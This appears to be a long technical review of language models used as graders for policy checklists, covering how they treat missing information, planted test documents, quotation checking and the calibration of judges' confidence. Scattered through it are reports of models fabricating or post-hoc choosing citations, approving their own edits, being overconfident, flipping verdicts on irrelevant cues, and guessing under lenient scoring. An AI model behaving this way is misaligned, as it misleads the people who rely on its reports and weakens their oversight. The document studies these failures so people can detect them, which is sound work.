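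Allowing "not stated" is useful even for the first kind of item. It distinguishes a policy that doesn't mention outside testing from one that rules it out, and it lets the grader answer accurately when it has information about a practice but cannot find it in the text. The score can still count "not stated" as a no, as long as the conversion happens after the grader answers.

A grader that lacks such an option, or ignores it, can also treat missing information as evidence that something is false. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about additions to the video game Minecraft that were missing from the documents the models could search. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B (2025) replied that the item was not recognised in the game and so would give none. The armor exists and gives four points of protection. A grader could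 likewise conclude that a company does no outside testing because its policy does not mention any.

The prompt has to define what missing information means, and models differ greatly in how well they follow the definition. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave models a record showing that some software had passed its tests, but not whether anyone had approved its release. The answer is unknown if the record may be incomplete, but no if the record lists every approval. The study presented the same facts under three rules: missing information was always unknown, always false, or false only for listed kinds of fact.

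In the 192 cases where the rule changed the answer, Llama 4 Scout (2025) was right under all three rules 18% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) 77% and Llama 4 Maverick (2025) 99%. DeepSeek's typical mistake was to answer "unknown" when the rule made the answer false. On a checklist, this mistake would mark items "unknown" that should be marked "no".

Models that can answer "not mentioned" do not always do so when they should. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested models on 123 confidentiality agreements and 17 statements, one of which was that the recipient may share information with employees. For each statement, the model had to decide whether the contract supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it. The seven commercial language models recognised 90% to 94% of the supported statements, but only 65% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 80% (Claude Sonnet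 5) of those the contract did not mention.

Some of these errors would not matter on a yes/no checklist, because "contradicted" and "not mentioned" both count as a no. But Zhang and colleagues asked three of the models to judge one statement about each of 93 contracts, twelve times per statement. In 15 cases, a model gave the same wrong answer all twelve times about something the contract did not mention, and in 13 of those cases the answer was "supported". The models probably did not answer from memory, since they would have had to know these particular contracts. They more likely mistook a related clause for the missing one, as graders did with medical papers.

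Older models supplied missing answers most often when the question called for judgement. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a human coder on 112 studies of virtual characters in teaching. When the coder had recorded a plain fact, such as the length of the study, as "not reported", Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) supplied a value in 12% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) in 29%. For categories that the coder had to infer from a description, such as the character's role, the rates were 68% and 81%.

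The option can also cause false no answers, because a grader may choose it instead of searching thoroughly. Among the 2025 models tested in *ContractEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported "no related clause" for 1.1% of the questions that had one, Claude Sonnet 4 for 2.5% and the GPT-4.1 models for 7%. A small Qwen3 model without extended reasoning did so for more than 30%. With a capable model, this error rate seems acceptable in exchange for being able to distinguish a document that omits something from one that denies it.

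### Planting documents that lack the answer

The most reliable way to test how a grader handles missing information is to give it documents with the answer removed. Documents that contradict the model's memory are not enough. GPT-5.6 Luna never answered from memory when the text contradicted it, so it would have scored perfectly on such a test.

One can start with a policy that meets an item, delete every passage that supports a yes, and produce a second copy of each version with an invented company name. For the item on outside testing, this gives four documents:

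| Company name | Passage on outside testing | Correct answer | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Present | Yes | The grader overlooks the passage |
| Invented | Present | Yes | The grader overlooks the passage, or the change of name removed something it needed |
| Real | Deleted | Not stated | Memory, or a related passage |
| Invented | Deleted | Not stated | A related passage |

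A grader that answers yes to the third document but not the fourth is probably using information about the company from its training data. If it answers yes to both, it is more likely misreading the remaining text. Answers to a few items could differ by chance, so the comparison needs many items and several companies.

Deleting the answer from a document is easy to get wrong, because a policy may repeat a commitment in its summary, a footnote or a table. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to make answerable questions unanswerable by editing the question or the text. Removing information cleanly was among the hardest edits for every model, while adding a contradiction was much easier. Models also tended to approve their own edits more readily than other models approved them, so a different model, or preferably a person, should search the edited document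 for anything that still supports a yes.

A test document with the answer removed should keep the related passages. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro removed the short scenarios that introduced their questions, which had led the search to related but insufficient passages, and all ten models they tested became better at reporting that they lacked the answer. A company policy planted as a test would therefore probably be too easy if its whole chapter on testing were cut. It should still describe the company's internal tests and omit only the commitment to involve outside experts.

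The two kinds of error need separate scores, as in *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction that distinguishes invented values from omitted ones. In the study by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o (2024) answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions about single documents, but it refused to answer more than 60% of the answerable ones. A test using only documents planted without the answer would have missed those refusals.

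## Checking the quotations given as evidence

Researchers began training language models to quote their sources so that readers could check an answer without searching for the evidence themselves. In 2022, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained GopherCite to support its answers with verbatim quotations. In 2023, Gao and colleagues published ALCE, the first benchmark for long answers with citations, which required models to cite passages for each sentence. Most current models copy quotations accurately, but the quotations often support only part of the answer.

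### Four tests for one quotation

Suppose a checklist includes the question "Does the policy require testing by outside experts before a model's release?" The grader answers yes and quotes the sentence "The company may consult outside experts before releasing a model." The policy contains this exact sentence, and the surrounding text does not change its meaning. But the correct answer is no, because "may" leaves the decision to the company, and the company could consult experts without having them test the model.

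A quotation has to pass four tests, and this one fails the test of support:

| Test | Question | A quotation that fails | What the checker has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Are these words in the document? | "Outside experts must test every model before release", when the policy has no such sentence | Nothing, since software can search for the words |
| Context | Do they mean the same thing in their original place? | The same words, taken from "We rejected a rule that outside experts must test every model before release" | The surrounding paragraph |
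| Support | Do they show that the item is met? | "The company may consult outside experts before releasing a model" | The item, its rule and the quotation |
| Override | Does anything elsewhere cancel or limit them? | "Outside experts must test every model before release", when a later section lets the chief executive waive this | The whole document |

An answer can be right even if its quotation fails a test. The grader may have misquoted a requirement that is in the policy, or quoted a weak sentence when there is a stronger one elsewhere. Someone should look for a better passage before changing a yes to a no.

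Software that removes invented quotations does not fix the other three problems. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a language model to list the legal references relevant to each issue in a court judgment, and a filter to remove those that did not appear in the text. About 28% of the remaining references were wrong by the annotators' standard. Most of these were in the judgment but were irrelevant to the issue.

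### Matching a quotation to the document

A simple text search often misses genuine quotations. Text from a PDF contains line breaks, words split by hyphens, and joined letters such as "fi" stored as a single character, while the model usually writes the same words cleanly. A procedure that allows for this has four steps:

1. Normalise both texts. Separate joined letters, make curly quotation marks and long dashes plain, ignore capitals, delete hyphens together with any line break after them, and reduce every run of spaces to one.
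2. Search for the whole quotation as an exact match.
3. If there is none, find the most similar passage. Accept it if at least 90% of the characters agree, and replace the grader's wording with the document's.
4. Send everything else to a person, along with the closest passage.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, used a matcher much like the first two steps. It also accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the fragments occurred in the right order. However, an ellipsis can hide a restriction. For example, "Outside experts must test every model ... before release" could come from a sentence that applies only to models "sold to governments", so the reviewer should see the full sentence.

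Thresholds for a near match vary widely. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how original a research paper is, accepts a similarity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) tried thresholds of 70, 75 and 80 out of 100. The exact threshold made little difference there, as 6.14% of quotations failed at the lowest and 7.74% at the highest.

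No similarity threshold reliably catches a change to one important word. If the policy says "Outside experts may test every model before release" and the grader quotes it with "must" instead of "may", seven of the eight words still match. The similarity is 0.875 by *OpenNovelty*'s formula and about 95% by character comparison. Step 3 therefore replaces the grader's wording before anyone judges whether the quotation supports the answer. A person should also review any difference in a number, a "not", or a word such as "may", "should" or "must".

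*QuanReview* (Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model for the human step. Its software compares human annotations of humanitarian reports with those of GPT-4.1 (2025), shows reviewers both versions highlighted in the text, and logs every decision. When reviewers resolved a conflict, they combined parts of both versions 83% of the time. If only the model found a record, the software queues it for another look instead of discarding it, because the human annotators may have missed it. A quotation that fails the check likewise deserves a second reading before anyone deletes it.

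### How often quotations are verbatim

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, tested six models on 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary question-answering service. The models answered from up to ten research articles per question and attached excerpts to their claims, with line numbers. An average answer contained about 31 excerpts. Software looked for each excerpt on the cited lines, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted those that did not match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. In the table, each of the first three columns includes the one before it:

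| Model | Exact match | Plus ellipses and formatting differences | Plus faithful paraphrases | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | 71.4% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 85.5% | 14.5% |

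A strict exact-match rule would reject a fifth of GPT-5.4's excerpts, although fewer than 1% were fabricated. GPT-5.4 often shortened passages with ellipses. Mistral Small 4 was the only model that fabricated many excerpts, and it also paraphrased about 23% of its excerpts. Gemini's sorting of the excerpts is approximate, since it agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 excerpts and found 16 of 19 fabrications.

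Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used exact matching on a far larger scale. MiMo v2.5 read descriptions of about 410,000 species and recorded traits such as size and toxicity, each with a quotation. Excluding cases where the model gave no value, the matching filter rejected 15% of its candidates. A later check found only 90.1% of the stored quotations word for word in the descriptions, although the filter should have removed all the others. The match is therefore worth running again on the final data.

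### Genuine quotations that support only part of a claim

Zhang and colleagues measured whether models copied quotations accurately and whether the quotations supported the models' claims. They gave fourteen models 222 questions and the relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Another model had written the questions from those guidelines. The fourteen models answered in two or three sentences, with a quotation after each claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotations alone established everything in the claim. On 70 cases, its verdicts agreed with those of two of the paper's authors, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81.

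The researchers also tried two remedies. One was a prompt that asked for a passage supporting "EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short passage. The other kept the original answers and had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the guideline sections for the missing evidence. The table shows results for eight of the models, as shares of all their claims:

| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported, new prompt | Fully supported after the search |
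|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 29.3% |

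Claude Opus 5's quotations were nearly always genuine and relevant, but often incomplete. In one answer it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week. The model wrote long sentences, which are harder to support in full, but this explains only part of the gap between it and GPT-5.4. For claims under 25 words, its quotations fully supported the claim 59% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

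The measured rate of support depends on which model judges it. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims with a verbatim quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 73.5% as fully supported, and Grok 4.3 rated only 53.6% that way. With either judge, quotations were copied verbatim far more often than they supported the claim.

Across all fourteen models, about 87% of the shortfalls were details that the quotation did not contain. On a checklist, this happens when an item has several requirements and the quotation covers only one. The remedy is to split the item or ask for a quotation for each requirement. Another 9% were claims that overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must". The grader makes this kind of error in the outside-testing example, where it treats "may" as a requirement.

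Simpler claims are easier to support. In Wang's study, the quotation supported the recorded value in all 100 stored records checked, but most of those values were single facts, and a model had written the descriptions in a fixed format. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines contained the answer to every question. A checklist grader faces many items with no supporting passage, so its quotations may well be worse than either study suggests. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) also found that models reliably identify the right document but are much worse at locating the exact passage.

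A second model can check whether a quotation supports the grader's answer if it sees only the item, the rule and the quotation. The second model needs checking too, because it can be as lenient as the grader. Kartáč and colleagues (2025) had veterinary experts judge 4,986 claims against their excerpts and found the experts generally stricter than the models. The correlation with the experts' judgements was 0.78 for Gemini 3.6 Flash but only 0.40 for the small Nemotron 3 Nano. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026), an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered "support" for 87% of the samples before the researchers trained it for the task.

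### Passages that override the quotation

Checking whether another passage overrides the quotation is the hardest test to automate because that passage may be far from the quotation. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied an easier version in which the models were given both sides of the evidence. The study used 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for a long time.

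The prompt told the models to answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways and gave three examples of that answer. Four current models still chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked them in a fresh prompt whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had taken a side. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable judgements.

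A checklist grader should get a separate question after each yes: "Does any other passage cancel this one, limit it or allow exceptions?" For a long policy, a keyword search for "unless", "waive", "except" and "at its discretion" would take little extra effort. It could find a clause that lets the chief executive waive outside testing, even if the model missed it.

### Quotations found after the answer

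A quotation can pass all four tests even if the model did not use it to reach the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite any document that supports that answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily added text changes which passage a model cites. They had Qwen2.5 7B (2024) answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the change, it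 gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set of web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The experiment shows that this small model chose citations partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence about where the original answers came from, because adding the four words also changed the material the model had to work with.

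If a quotation passes the four tests, the yes is correct and can be scored without knowing how the model found the quotation. How the model found it matters when someone wants to know why a grader made a mistake. Deleting the quoted passage and grading the document again, as in the earlier test with planted documents, shows whether the grader needs that passage to answer yes.

### Why a no is harder to check than a yes

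When a grader answers yes, a reader can confirm that the document contains a suitable passage by checking one quotation in its context, unless another section overrides it. Confirming a no requires reading the whole document, because a suitable passage could be anywhere in it. With a no, the grader can return at most the closest passage and a list of the sections it read. These may explain the answer, but they cannot rule out a better passage elsewhere.

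Quotations therefore help most with the errors that ordinary review misses. In the earlier 40-item example, the lenient grader gave 35 yes answers, of which 12 were false. A reviewer who spent a minute on each quotation could read them all in 35 minutes, and would reject any that resembled "may consult outside experts". Checking the five no answers could take longer, because each might require searching the entire policy. But the reviewer has to read the quotations critically. Kartáč and colleagues point to research in which citations made readers less critical of an answer, whether or not the citations were correct.

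Models also have more trouble identifying missing information than information that is present. *AbsenceBench* (2025) attributes this to the attention mechanism, which relates the parts of a text to one another and so cannot attend to a sentence that is missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared how well a model judge detects wrong facts and missing facts in notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and gave the judge the transcript of the consultation. The eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%.

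Changing the wording of the prompt or adding votes did not help much, but listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one did. A checklist already provides such a list, so a checklist grader should avoid the worst of this problem. Even with the list, though, the two best methods found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, while wrongly flagging 3% and 6% of the correct notes.

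### Whether asking for quotations reduces false yes answers

A grader that must quote a passage for every yes might answer no when it cannot find one. No published study appears to have run the same checklist grader with and without this requirement and compared the false yes answers.

In the closest test, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a model judge looked for errors in 166 answers that other models had written from source passages. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each reported error, false alarms fell 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before. Either the numbering or the citation rule could have caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them together. They estimated that stating precisely what counted as an error had a much larger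 effect, removing about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer. A false alarm resembles a false yes on a checklist, since in both cases the judge reports something that is not there, so a clear rule for each item may also prevent more false yes answers than a required quotation does.

A small experiment in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) suggests the opposite. GLM-4 (2024) filtered false alarms out of a scanner's alerts, and it removed one more when the researchers dropped the step that located the evidence. But without that step, it also discarded more genuine alerts.

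Some systems reject any positive answer whose quotation does not match the document, as *OpenNovelty* does automatically. For most current models this would remove few false yes answers, because these models rarely fabricate quotations. If 2% of the lenient grader's quotations were fabricated, rejecting them would remove on average about a quarter of one false yes out of twelve. Requiring an exact match would remove more, but at DeepSeek V3.2's rate of exact matches it would also turn six or seven of the 23 correct yes answers into a no, along with three or four of the twelve false ones. These figures assume that misquotations are equally common in correct and false yes answers, but they may be more common in false ones, where the grader has no suitable passage to copy.

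An easy, direct test would be to grade the same documents with two prompts that differ only in whether a yes requires a quotation, then measure both error rates against the human reference. The true positive rate matters as much as the true negative rate, because a grader that must produce a single quotation may answer no when the evidence for an item is spread over several passages.

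## Whether a grader's confidence matches its accuracy

Checking every supporting quotation takes time, but if a grader also reports its confidence, people could check only the answers given with low confidence. This depends on good calibration, but most of the language models researchers have tested as judges reported far more confidence than their accuracy justified.

### Three sources of confidence

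The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models choose the better of two answers and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. A model generates this score as text, like the rest of its reply, so a score of 95 may not mean it is right in 95% of similar cases.

Confidence can also be calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence in "yes" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Some companies do not disclose these probabilities, and Tian and colleagues report them for only eight of their fourteen models. The probabilities are probably less informative when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning may already have determined the answer.

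Another way to estimate confidence is to run the grader several times on the same item and count how often it answers yes. Nine yes answers in ten runs give a confidence of 0.9. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and the result measures reliability rather than accuracy, so a grader that misreads an item the same way in every run will appear 100% confident.

### The reliability curve and two scores

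Suppose a grader gives 100 yes answers at 95% confidence, and 75 of them are right. The grader is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To make this comparison at all levels of confidence, researchers group the answers by confidence and plot each group's share of right answers against its average confidence. The result is called a reliability curve, though it shows calibration rather than agreement between runs. A well-calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point for 95% confidence lies 20 percentage points below it.

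Expected calibration error turns the curve into one number by averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The measured calibration error depends on how the answers are grouped, and small groups inflate it. If a perfectly calibrated grader is right 80% of the time and each group holds only ten answers, chance alone produces an error of about ten percentage points.

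The Brier score is calculated without grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. The 100 yes answers, 75 of them right and all given 95% confidence, score (75 × 0.05² + 25 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.228. If the grader had given them all a confidence of 75%, its Brier score would be 0.188 and its calibration error zero. Its confidence would still be useless for deciding which answers to check, because it would be the same for right and wrong answers.

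### Overconfident yes answers in a pooled figure

Now suppose the grader also gives 300 no answers at 95% confidence, and 297 are right:

| Answers | Number | Confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 95% | 75% | 20 points too confident |
| No | 300 | 95% | 99% | 4 points too cautious |
| All | 400 | 95% | 93% | 2 points too confident |

The pooled calibration error is only 2 points, but the errors calculated separately are 20 points for yes answers and 4 for no answers, or 8 on average. One way to keep the two apart is to group answers by the probability of yes, which puts a yes at 95% confidence in the top group and a no at 95% confidence in the bottom group.

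This grader's error rates are good. It finds 75 of the 78 met items, a true positive rate of 96%, and correctly rejects 297 of the 322 unmet ones, a true negative rate of 92%. Its yes answers are unreliable because the documents meet only about 20% of the items, which leaves many unmet items it could wrongly mark as met. With the same two rates on documents that meet 60% of the items, about 95% of its yes answers and 94% of its no answers would be right, so its stated confidence of 95% would almost exactly match its accuracy. Calibration therefore has to be measured on documents like those the grader will be used on.

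### Tests of language models as judges

Tian and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for each source of confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Word probability | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
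| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 64.6 | 68.9 |

The accuracy column covers the runs in which the model stated its confidence as a number. For six of the eight models with all three figures, this stated confidence matched accuracy best, though still poorly. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in nearly all of its ten runs, although more than a third of its choices were wrong.

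Several models scored below chance, which suggests that the scoring was unusually strict. JudgeBench's own procedure is to present each pair in both orders and count a verdict as wrong if it changes. If Tian and colleagues did the same, the table exaggerates the models' overconfidence, because a model's confidence refers to a single verdict while its score depends on two. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 had a fairly small calibration error on the same test.

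In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from mathematics to summaries. The eight small open models in their main test had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%. The researchers used fixed rules, such as matching the final number, to decide which answers were correct, so some of the judges' apparent errors on open-ended tasks may be errors in the rules.

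Scoring rules can also encourage models to guess on factual questions instead of abstaining. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

### Decision models as judges

Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. TypeSafe introduced one called Jev in September 2026 and advertised its probabilities as calibrated. Perplexity's Decider is an open decision model. Two papers from September and October 2026 tested models of this kind. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and Decider with three language models, and declare no incentives from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, who work at universities in Göttingen and Bielefeld, tested eight decision models and seven language models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

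Rao and Callison-Burch used 5,003 human-labelled judgements from seven public datasets. Two sets consisted entirely of yes/no items, with 819 judgements on students' chemistry answers and 406 on chatbots' health advice. The false yes rate below is the share of unmet items that a judge marked as met, and the false no rate is the share of met items that it marked as unmet:

| Judge | Chemistry: false yes / false no | Calibration error | Health: false yes / false no | Calibration error |
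|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 34.9% / 9.7% | 0.056 | 31.4% / 15.1% | 0.070 |
| Decider | 28.9% / 14.0% | 0.084 | 41.5% / 16.5% | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.1% / 16.8% | – | 17.0% / 40.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.1% / 25.9% | – | 22.3% / 18.8% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.4% / 14.2% | – | 23.9% / 23.4% | – |

Neither paper had the language models report their confidence, so the comparison does not measure their calibration. For the decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch grouped the answers by the probability of yes, so underconfident no answers could not cancel out overconfident yes answers.

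Jev's calibration error was low, yet it marked about a third of the unmet items as met. When the researchers left out the definitions of "met" and "unmet", its false yes rate on the chemistry answers rose to 61.1%, but its calibration error rose only to 0.077. A well-calibrated grader can still give many false yes answers. If Jev gives ten items a probability of 0.6 each and six of them are met, it is perfectly calibrated on those items, but counting each one as a yes produces four false yes answers. Adding up the probabilities, as Wei and colleagues did with their checklists, gives the correct total of six.

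The other sets used rating scales, and on some of these the judges' scores differed from the human scores by a nearly constant amount. On a five-level scale for essays by learners of English, Jev averaged 1.25 levels below the human label, GPT-5.6 Luna 1.28, DeepSeek 1.16, Gemini 0.77 and the Decider 0.46. About 0.2 levels of each gap come from rounding half levels up in the human labels. Raising all of Jev's ratings by one level increased its exact matches with the human labels from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% match rate between the two human raters.

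Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria, such as judging the essays by the standard of other learners. The offset also depends on the material. Jev and the three language models rated how engaging replies were in two collections of dialogues, using identical wording for both. Their ratings were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on one collection, but at most 0.31 too low on the other.

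Lukassen and colleagues had their judges choose the better of two answers, so there were no human scores to measure an offset against. On 439 pairs covering everyday requests, calibration errors ranged from 0.07, for the Decider and D1, to 0.25 for Solar Decide, which was 90% confident on average and right 67% of the time. The ranking changed on mathematics and science questions. Clef's error fell from 0.18 to 0.02, while Kev 4B's rose from 0.10 to 0.20 because the model was right 99% of the time but much less confident.

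Irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of even a well-calibrated judge. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Perplexity's Decider changed 26 of 100 verdicts, beyond those that changed when the question was simply repeated. Qwen3.8-27B, the language model Perplexity built it from, changed 6. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

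Decision models are attractive because they are cheaper. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much.

### Reviewing only the unsure answers

In selective review, a person checks every answer below a confidence threshold and accepts the rest. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes this as a way to save expensive models and human reviewers for uncertain decisions. The results of Tian and colleagues show what would happen with stated confidence:

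| Model | All verdicts right | Above 85: share accepted, share right | Above 90: share accepted, share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 74.3%, 69.2% | 38.0%, 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 74.3%, 48.5% | 43.1%, 53.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 94.9%, 20.5% | 88.9%, 19.6% |

Raising the confidence threshold helps with GPT-4.1, but one in six accepted verdicts is still wrong, and a person has to check 62% of the verdicts. It doesn't help with Mistral Nemo, which is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

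Jev's confidence helped predict its errors on chemistry judgements but not on learners' essays. On a larger set of 8,392 chemistry judgements, it was wrong 46.1% of the time when its probability of yes was between 0.4 and 0.6, and less than 10% of the time when it was above 0.9 or below 0.1. On the essays, it was wrong 86% to 87% of the time whether its confidence was low, medium or high. A constant offset affects sure and unsure ratings equally, so a reviewer who saw only the unsure ones would miss most of the errors.

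Passing the unsure answers to another model does not solve this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev and the three language models, and accuracy rose at most 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The second model never received Jev's confident errors, and it would seldom have corrected them, because the language models mostly made the same ones. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since the human raters had disagreed on most of those from the rating scales. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overlap, in that the prompts that changed decision models' verdicts also tended to change those of the language models from 2026.

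The lenient grader in the earlier 40-item example gave 35 yes answers at 0.9 confidence, and 12 of them were false. If only answers below 0.8 confidence went to a reviewer, the reviewer would see none of these errors. People should therefore also read a random sample of the confident yes answers. If a quarter of those answers are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain about five errors. Another option, used in the tests on medical papers, is to refer items on which a person and a model disagree, which doesn't rely on the model's confidence.

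### Recalibration on human labels

Recalibration replaces a grader's confidence with a figure that matches its record on human-labelled answers. Two common methods work with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, which moves every probability towards or away from 50%. Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another:

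corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

The grader with 100 yes and 300 no answers gives each one 95% confidence. Temperature scaling treats yes and no alike, so it would only lower every answer's confidence to 93%. Platt scaling, applied to the probability of yes with a = 0.97 and b = −1.75, lowers confidence in the yes answers to 75% and raises it in the no answers to 99%. A review threshold of 90% then sends all 100 yes answers to a person, who can find 25 of the grader's 28 errors. Before the correction, the same threshold would have sent no answers for review, so all 28 errors would have been missed. The person still has to read all 100 yes answers, because recalibration cannot separate right and wrong yes answers that started with the same confidence.

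A correction fitted on one kind of document can do harm on another. On documents that meet 60% of the items, the correction above would lower confidence in the yes answers to 75%, even though 95% of them are right. Afrin and Shihab tested this risk by fitting corrections on one task and applying them to another. Platt scaling did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task. Because the scaling methods also differ, the new labels may not explain the whole difference.

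Similar accuracy on both tasks is also weak evidence that a correction will transfer from one to the other. The difference in accuracy correlated only weakly with how badly a correction transferred (0.25 when one model had written the answers and 0.09 when another had). Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task or assumptions about how it differs from the old one.

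## The NeurIPS 2024 assistant for authors' checklists

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to submit a completed checklist with every paper. Its questions include whether the paper discusses its limitations and reports error bars. Authors answer yes, no or NA (not applicable) and justify each answer. In 2024, authors who volunteered could have a language model check their answers before the deadline. The model was GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the results are now mainly of interest for how the experiment's design shaped them.

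### GPT-4 on 119 checklist questions

A year earlier, Liu and Shah (2023) had tested in *ReviewerGPT?* whether GPT-4 could answer such questions. They took 15 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2022, ten at random and five chosen to include research with human participants. They kept only the questions that the papers' authors had answered with yes, which left 119 answers on 16 checklist items. A whole paper did not fit into GPT-4's prompt, so they pasted in the sections most relevant to each question, and the model did not have to find them. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they used the majority answer. Liu alone labelled the correct answers, after seeing what the papers' authors had answered, and accepted their answers on unfamiliar subjects.

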